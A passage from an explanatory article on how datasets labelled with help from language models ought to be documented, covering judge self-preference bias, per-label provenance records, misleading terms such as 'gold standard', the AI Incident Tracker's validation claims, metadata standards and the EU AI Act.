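Self-preference doesn't seem to decline as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less likely to favour their own output and were sometimes more likely to. Model judges can also favour systems similar to themselves. Clarke and Dietz cite work by Krisztian Balog and colleagues in which model judges clearly favoured search systems that used language models for ranking.

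A fairly small bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose chatbot A answers 80% of questions correctly and chatbot B 84%, and a judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. The judge runs on the same model as A, so it rates A's wrong answers as plausible and accepts 40% of them, but only 10% of B's. A's measured score is 0.95 × 80 + 0.40 × 20 = 84%, and B's is 0.95 × 84 + 0.10 × 16, or about 81%.

Hiding which chatbot wrote each answer wouldn't help here, because the judge accepts A's mistakes because of their content. A judge from another company would probably help, but it may share some of A's mistakes. It is more dependable to have people label a random sample of each chatbot's answers and use those labels to correct the two scores separately, as with the robot incidents in two cities.

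## How to describe labels that a model helped to make

To correct a count, or to avoid scoring a model against its own mistakes, users have to know which labels a model made. The dataset's makers know this when they publish, but if they don't write it down, users usually can't work it out later.

### What users need to know

| What the makers should state | Why a user needs it |
|---|---|
| Who or what made each label, and from which text | a model that read only the headline can't have known about an injury in the last paragraph |
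| The model, its version and the date of the run | labels from two versions may not be comparable |
| The full prompt and codebook | the definition may exclude cases that the category's name suggests |
| Rules for parsing, merging, voting and cut-offs | the stored label may differ from the model's answer |
| Items without a label, and the reason | refusals can remove one kind of item more than others |
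| How many labels people checked, how they chose them, and whether they saw the model's label first | approving a suggestion is weak evidence that it was right |
| Error rates for each category, with intervals | overall accuracy can hide a category that the model labels badly |
| Uses that the labels don't support | the makers know the weak points better than a newcomer does |
| Who answers for the labels | people who dispute a label need someone to write to |

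Most of these facts are the same for the whole dataset, so its makers can put them in one note. But who made a label, and whether a person checked it, can differ between items.

### One column with two kinds of label

Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, studied 112 papers on AI agents for social good, in areas such as disaster response and public health. They recorded eight features of each paper, including whether it named a place and whether anyone had tried the system in the real world. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B labelled all the candidate papers from their titles and abstracts. One of the researchers then labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' answers.

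The final dataset gives each paper one "consensus" label per feature. For the 50 papers, it is the researcher's label. For the other 62, it comes from the model that had agreed better with the researcher on that feature, which was Llama for the system's autonomy and GPT-4o for everything else. The word "consensus" is misleading because each label is one labeller's answer, even where the other model disagreed.

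Nemkova and colleagues describe all this openly, and using the human labels they had was sensible. But the column can mislead other people who use it, because its two kinds of label are not equally reliable. On real-world testing, GPT-4o matched the researcher for 70% of the 50 papers, with a kappa of 0.48. If the same rate held for the other 62, the researcher would have labelled about 19 of them differently.

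The true number is probably lower, because the 50 papers include many hard cases. The models disagreed about the relevance of 18 of them, and another 15 were disputed cases of real-world testing. The remaining 17 came from a stratified random draw. Nemkova and colleagues therefore call their agreement figures a conservative lower bound for the whole collection. Agreement is plausibly higher across the whole collection, but the figures don't establish a lower bound. Even for a random sample of 50, the 95% interval around 70% would run from 56% to 81%, and the two models may share mistakes on papers where they agree.

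This selection also means that a user can't learn much by comparing the two parts of the dataset. If the human-labelled papers reported more real-world testing than the others, the cause could be the labeller or the choice of papers.

The source can even differ between two labels for the same paper. The study's main finding is that 82 of the 112 papers name no place, so the researchers checked the geography label by hand for all 112 after the consensus labels were in place. The 62 labels from the model are therefore model-assisted for geography but still model labels for real-world testing. Describing the whole dataset as "50 human, 62 model" would leave out the hand check of geography, and describing it as "checked by hand" would be false for real-world testing.

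### A record for each label

The remedy is to keep a provenance record, which describes how each label was made. The table shows three examples for news reports about delivery robots.

| Report | Stored label | Source | Model's label | Did the person see it first? | Chance of entering the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 417 | hazard | model | hazard | no person involved | 6% |
| 418 | incident | human | hazard | no | 6% |
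| 419 | unrelated | model-assisted | hazard | yes | 6% |

A user can use the "source" column to leave report 419 out of a test set, or to repeat an analysis with human labels only. The model's own label still matters after a person has replaced it, because methods such as prediction-powered inference compare the human and model labels for the same items. If the dataset overwrites the model's answer in report 418, users can no longer see that the model made an error.

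The last column records each report's probability of entering the audit, which those corrections also require. In the collection of 112 papers, the 50 that the researcher labeled can't serve as an ordinary audit sample because most were chosen because they were difficult. When two models have labeled every item, as in this project, storing both sets of labels also lets users find the items on which the models disagreed. Nemkova and colleagues estimate that the models disagreed on about 400 individual labels, too many for the team to settle by hand.

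### What the usual descriptions promise

Makers often replace such details with a word or two.

| Wording | What its author promises | What readers may wrongly assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | these labels are the standard for a stated purpose | someone has checked them against the world |
| Gold standard | they come from the most trusted method available | people made them without help |
| Human-verified | a person compared every one of these labels with its item and could change it | the person judged independently |
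| Expert-validated | people with relevant expertise tested the pipeline | experts checked every label, or the test went well |
| Silver | they come from a cheaper method than the best one | someone knows how much worse they are |
| Model-assigned | a model chose them and no person decided on them | nobody has measured the errors |

It helps to keep "verified" for individual labels and "validated" for pipelines. If people checked 5% of a dataset, the dataset is not human-verified, though its pipeline may be validated. A description that uses "validated" also needs to give the measured agreement. The abstract of the study on social good mentions human validation on 50 papers but omits the result. For GPT-4o, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.68 depending on the feature.

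"Gold" is also used more loosely now. Fang and colleagues describe one way to get gold-standard labels, in which a strong language model labels some items and people verify them. They say this saves time, and suggest using a different model from the one under test. But reviewers tend to accept plausible suggestions, so the labels may be biased towards the answers of the labelling model and of any model that makes similar mistakes. "Model-assisted" would be a more accurate name for these labels.

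"Model-assigned" implies the least about a label's quality and is often the honest choice. It needn't discourage users, because a model-assigned label with a known error rate can be more useful than a human-verified label whose error rate is unknown.

### How the AI Incident Tracker describes its labels

Mylius, who built the AI Incident Tracker, wrote in April 2025 that, based on spot-checks, about 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. Some ratings were much further off. He called the trends "illustrative" and announced a further study.

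By 12 May 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a much stronger description on its page for individual incidents. It called the tool's agreement with expert consensus "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts" and referred to a forthcoming article. It published its pilot study on 30 June. In late November, the sentence about expert agreement was also on its page of yearly trends, although a few days earlier the home page of its *AI Incident Tracker* still had a notice that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed".

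Both descriptions can be true if ten incidents don't count as a systematic study. But visitors to the trends page see only the more favourable one there. The pilot is weak evidence for that description, because the comparison favoured the models and the team revised a prompt using the test incidents. "Comparable" also means little for severity, because the pilot's two reviewers often disagreed on it.

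It is also unclear which labels the sentence covers. The pages credit a pipeline by Arcola AI but don't give a model or version. The tracker used Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the pilot, but the model that reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies was Claude Opus 4.6 with the revised prompt. The trends page now offers severity ratings for 13 categories of harm. The pilot covered ten, so at least three of the current categories are untested.

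The Initiative does tell visitors that a language model produced the classifications, that some are probably wrong, and that they should treat trends as indicative. A more accurate version of the disputed sentence would be about as long: "In a pilot on ten incidents, several models matched two reviewers' agreed ratings about as often as the reviewers matched each other, except on EU risk level. A larger study is planned."

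### What existing standards ask for

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a standard list of questions about how and why they made it. The list covers values inferred from other data, including a model's guesses, and whether anyone verified them. It does not cover prompts, model versions or error rates for each category.

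A newer schema from Bridge2AI, a US programme for biomedical datasets, has a field for machine annotation tools and another for their known accuracy. Dataset makers fill in these fields for a whole dataset or part of one, so they could describe 62 model-labelled papers separately from 50 human-labelled ones. This becomes awkward when the source of the labels differs between features. The accuracy field takes any text, so a dataset maker could enter "95%" without saying whose labels were the reference.

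Other standards are meant to make such information readable by software. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains Croissant, a metadata format that its *Croissant Format Specification* presents as a common way to describe datasets to different machine learning tools. An extension, the *Croissant RAI Specification*, adds fields about responsible use, including one for the annotation protocol. MLCommons defines this field as a single piece of text about the whole dataset. Software can check that the text exists, but it cannot detect whether a dataset described as "labelled by experts with AI support" contains thousands of labels that no expert saw.

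The AI conference NeurIPS requires some of these fields when researchers submit a dataset. In NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, they have to list tasks the dataset was not designed for and conditions under which they expect it to fail. If they have measured where the labels fail, this is a good place to state which uses the labels don't support.

The guide for social scientists by Fang and colleagues gives the most thorough advice on documenting the model's run. They recommend recording every version of the prompts, the model versions, the settings and the time of each request. Their example program logs one entry per item, with the model, the random seed, the complete prompt, the score and the model's reasoning. The entry has no field for whether a person later checked or changed the score. Fang and colleagues also warn that such logs can contain personal or copyrighted text. Dataset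 makers who can't publish the logs could still release the prompt template and an identifier for each text.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation that includes information on their training data. The provisions on labelling, Article 10 and Annex IV, cover only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of these systems to manage their training and testing data, including how they label it. The data must be as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant. Neither provision mentions labels made by models or requires error rates by category. A provider might argue that "a language model labelled the data" describes the procedure, but a regulator could reasonably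 want to know how the provider checked for errors.

The duties in Article 10 and Annex IV don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, they will affect a research dataset or a public incident database only indirectly, when a provider uses its labels to build or test a high-risk system.

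Bridge2AI's two fields, the example log and the two provisions of the Act have no specific place to record whether reviewers saw the model's answer first, so a dataset maker could follow them and still leave this out.

### A statement for an invented dataset

This statement is for an imaginary dataset of news reports about delivery robots. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Topic | Statement |
|---|---|
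| Categories | Each report describes an incident (a robot hurt someone), a hazard (a robot nearly hurt someone) or neither ("unrelated"). |
| Source of the labels | A language model assigned 9,150 of the 10,000 labels with no human decision. People assigned 600 without seeing the model's label. An editor decided 250 after seeing it, because the model had been unsure. The "source" column identifies each kind. |
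| Model | Example-LM 3, version of 12 March 2026, run once in April 2026 at temperature 0. It read the headline and the first 500 words. |
| Prompt and codebook | The download includes prompt 7 and codebook 2.1. Damage to property alone does not count as an incident. |
| Post-processing | The software accepted only the three category names and retried unusable answers twice. It did not merge categories or take votes. |
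| Missing labels | Another 200 reports have no label, because the model refused (60) or gave no usable answer (140). An editor read 50 of these at random and found 6 incidents, so incidents may be more common among them. |
| Human check | Two trained coders independently labelled the 600 reports, which we drew at random, and read each in full. They agreed on 88% (kappa 0.67). A senior editor settled the rest. |
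| Errors: incidents | The model found 85% of incidents (71–93%). Of its incident labels, 68% were right (54–79%). |
| Errors: hazards | The model found 70% of hazards (60–78%). Of its hazard labels, 72% were right (62–81%). |
| Errors: unrelated | The model recognised 95% of unrelated reports (93–97%). Of its "unrelated" labels, 97% were right (94–98%). |
| Number of incidents | The model labelled 820 of the 10,000 reports as incidents. After correction with the human labels, our estimate is about 650 (490–815). |
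| Unsupported uses | Do not compare cities or newspapers, because we have not measured errors for each. Do not cite a single model label as proof that a company's robot hurt someone. To test other models, use only the 600 human labels. |
| Responsibility | The Robot Safety Desk answers for all labels, accepts challenges by email and publishes corrections every month. |

The model's labels matched the human labels for 544 of the 600 reports, so the makers could truthfully have written "91% accurate, validated by trained coders" instead. A journalist who read only that description would probably report 820 incidents, and a company with a robot on the list wouldn't learn that about a third of the model's incident labels are wrong.

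The statement is quick to write. Nearly all the work is in the audit, which the makers need to do anyway if they want to know how good their labels are.

### What happens to caveats when people reuse the labels

One objection to describing labels in this way is that few people will read the description, and that those who reuse the labels will drop the caveats. For example, the *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), reprints a chart from the AI Incident Tracker of AI incidents per year, divided by type of risk. The report came out on 5 March 2026, almost four months before the pilot study. Nothing in the chart's caption or source line indicates that a language model chose the risk types. The model's labels affect the division into types, but not the yearly totals. The caption also describes the chart as showing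 how the severity of incidents has changed, when it shows the number of incidents of each type.

Others who reused the classifications have been more careful. Six weeks earlier, Booth (2026) used the same tracker in a TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, and told readers that a language model sorts the reports and that the approach has "yet to be fully validated". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page offers a copy of the classifications for 988 incidents, with a note that they "were generated automatically". The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, so the copy may come from an earlier run, but the note gives no model, version or date to confirm this.

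Caveats sometimes get lost, but makers can make this less likely by attaching them to whatever people copy. A note on a website is left behind when someone downloads the data or takes a picture of a chart, but a column named "risk_type_model" stays in the file and a line inside the chart stays in the picture. The OECD's incident monitor does something similar with text. The summary in its record *AI-Generated Content Causes Misinformation and Media Scandal in Germany* (2026) ends with "[AI generated]", so anyone who copies the paragraph also copies the label unless they delete it. Makers can also supply a short credit line, such as "Risk types assigned by a language model, not individually checked".

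A corrected estimate is more useful than a caveat that trends are "indicative", which could apply to almost any dataset and gives readers no way to adjust the numbers. Someone who copies "about 650 incidents" has a better number than the uncorrected 820, even if they never read how the makers calculated it.

If a category is too unreliable for its likely uses, the dataset's makers can leave it out of the public charts until it improves. The MIT AI Risk Initiative could have left out the EU risk levels, the weakest ratings in its pilot, until the revised prompt had passed a test on new incidents.
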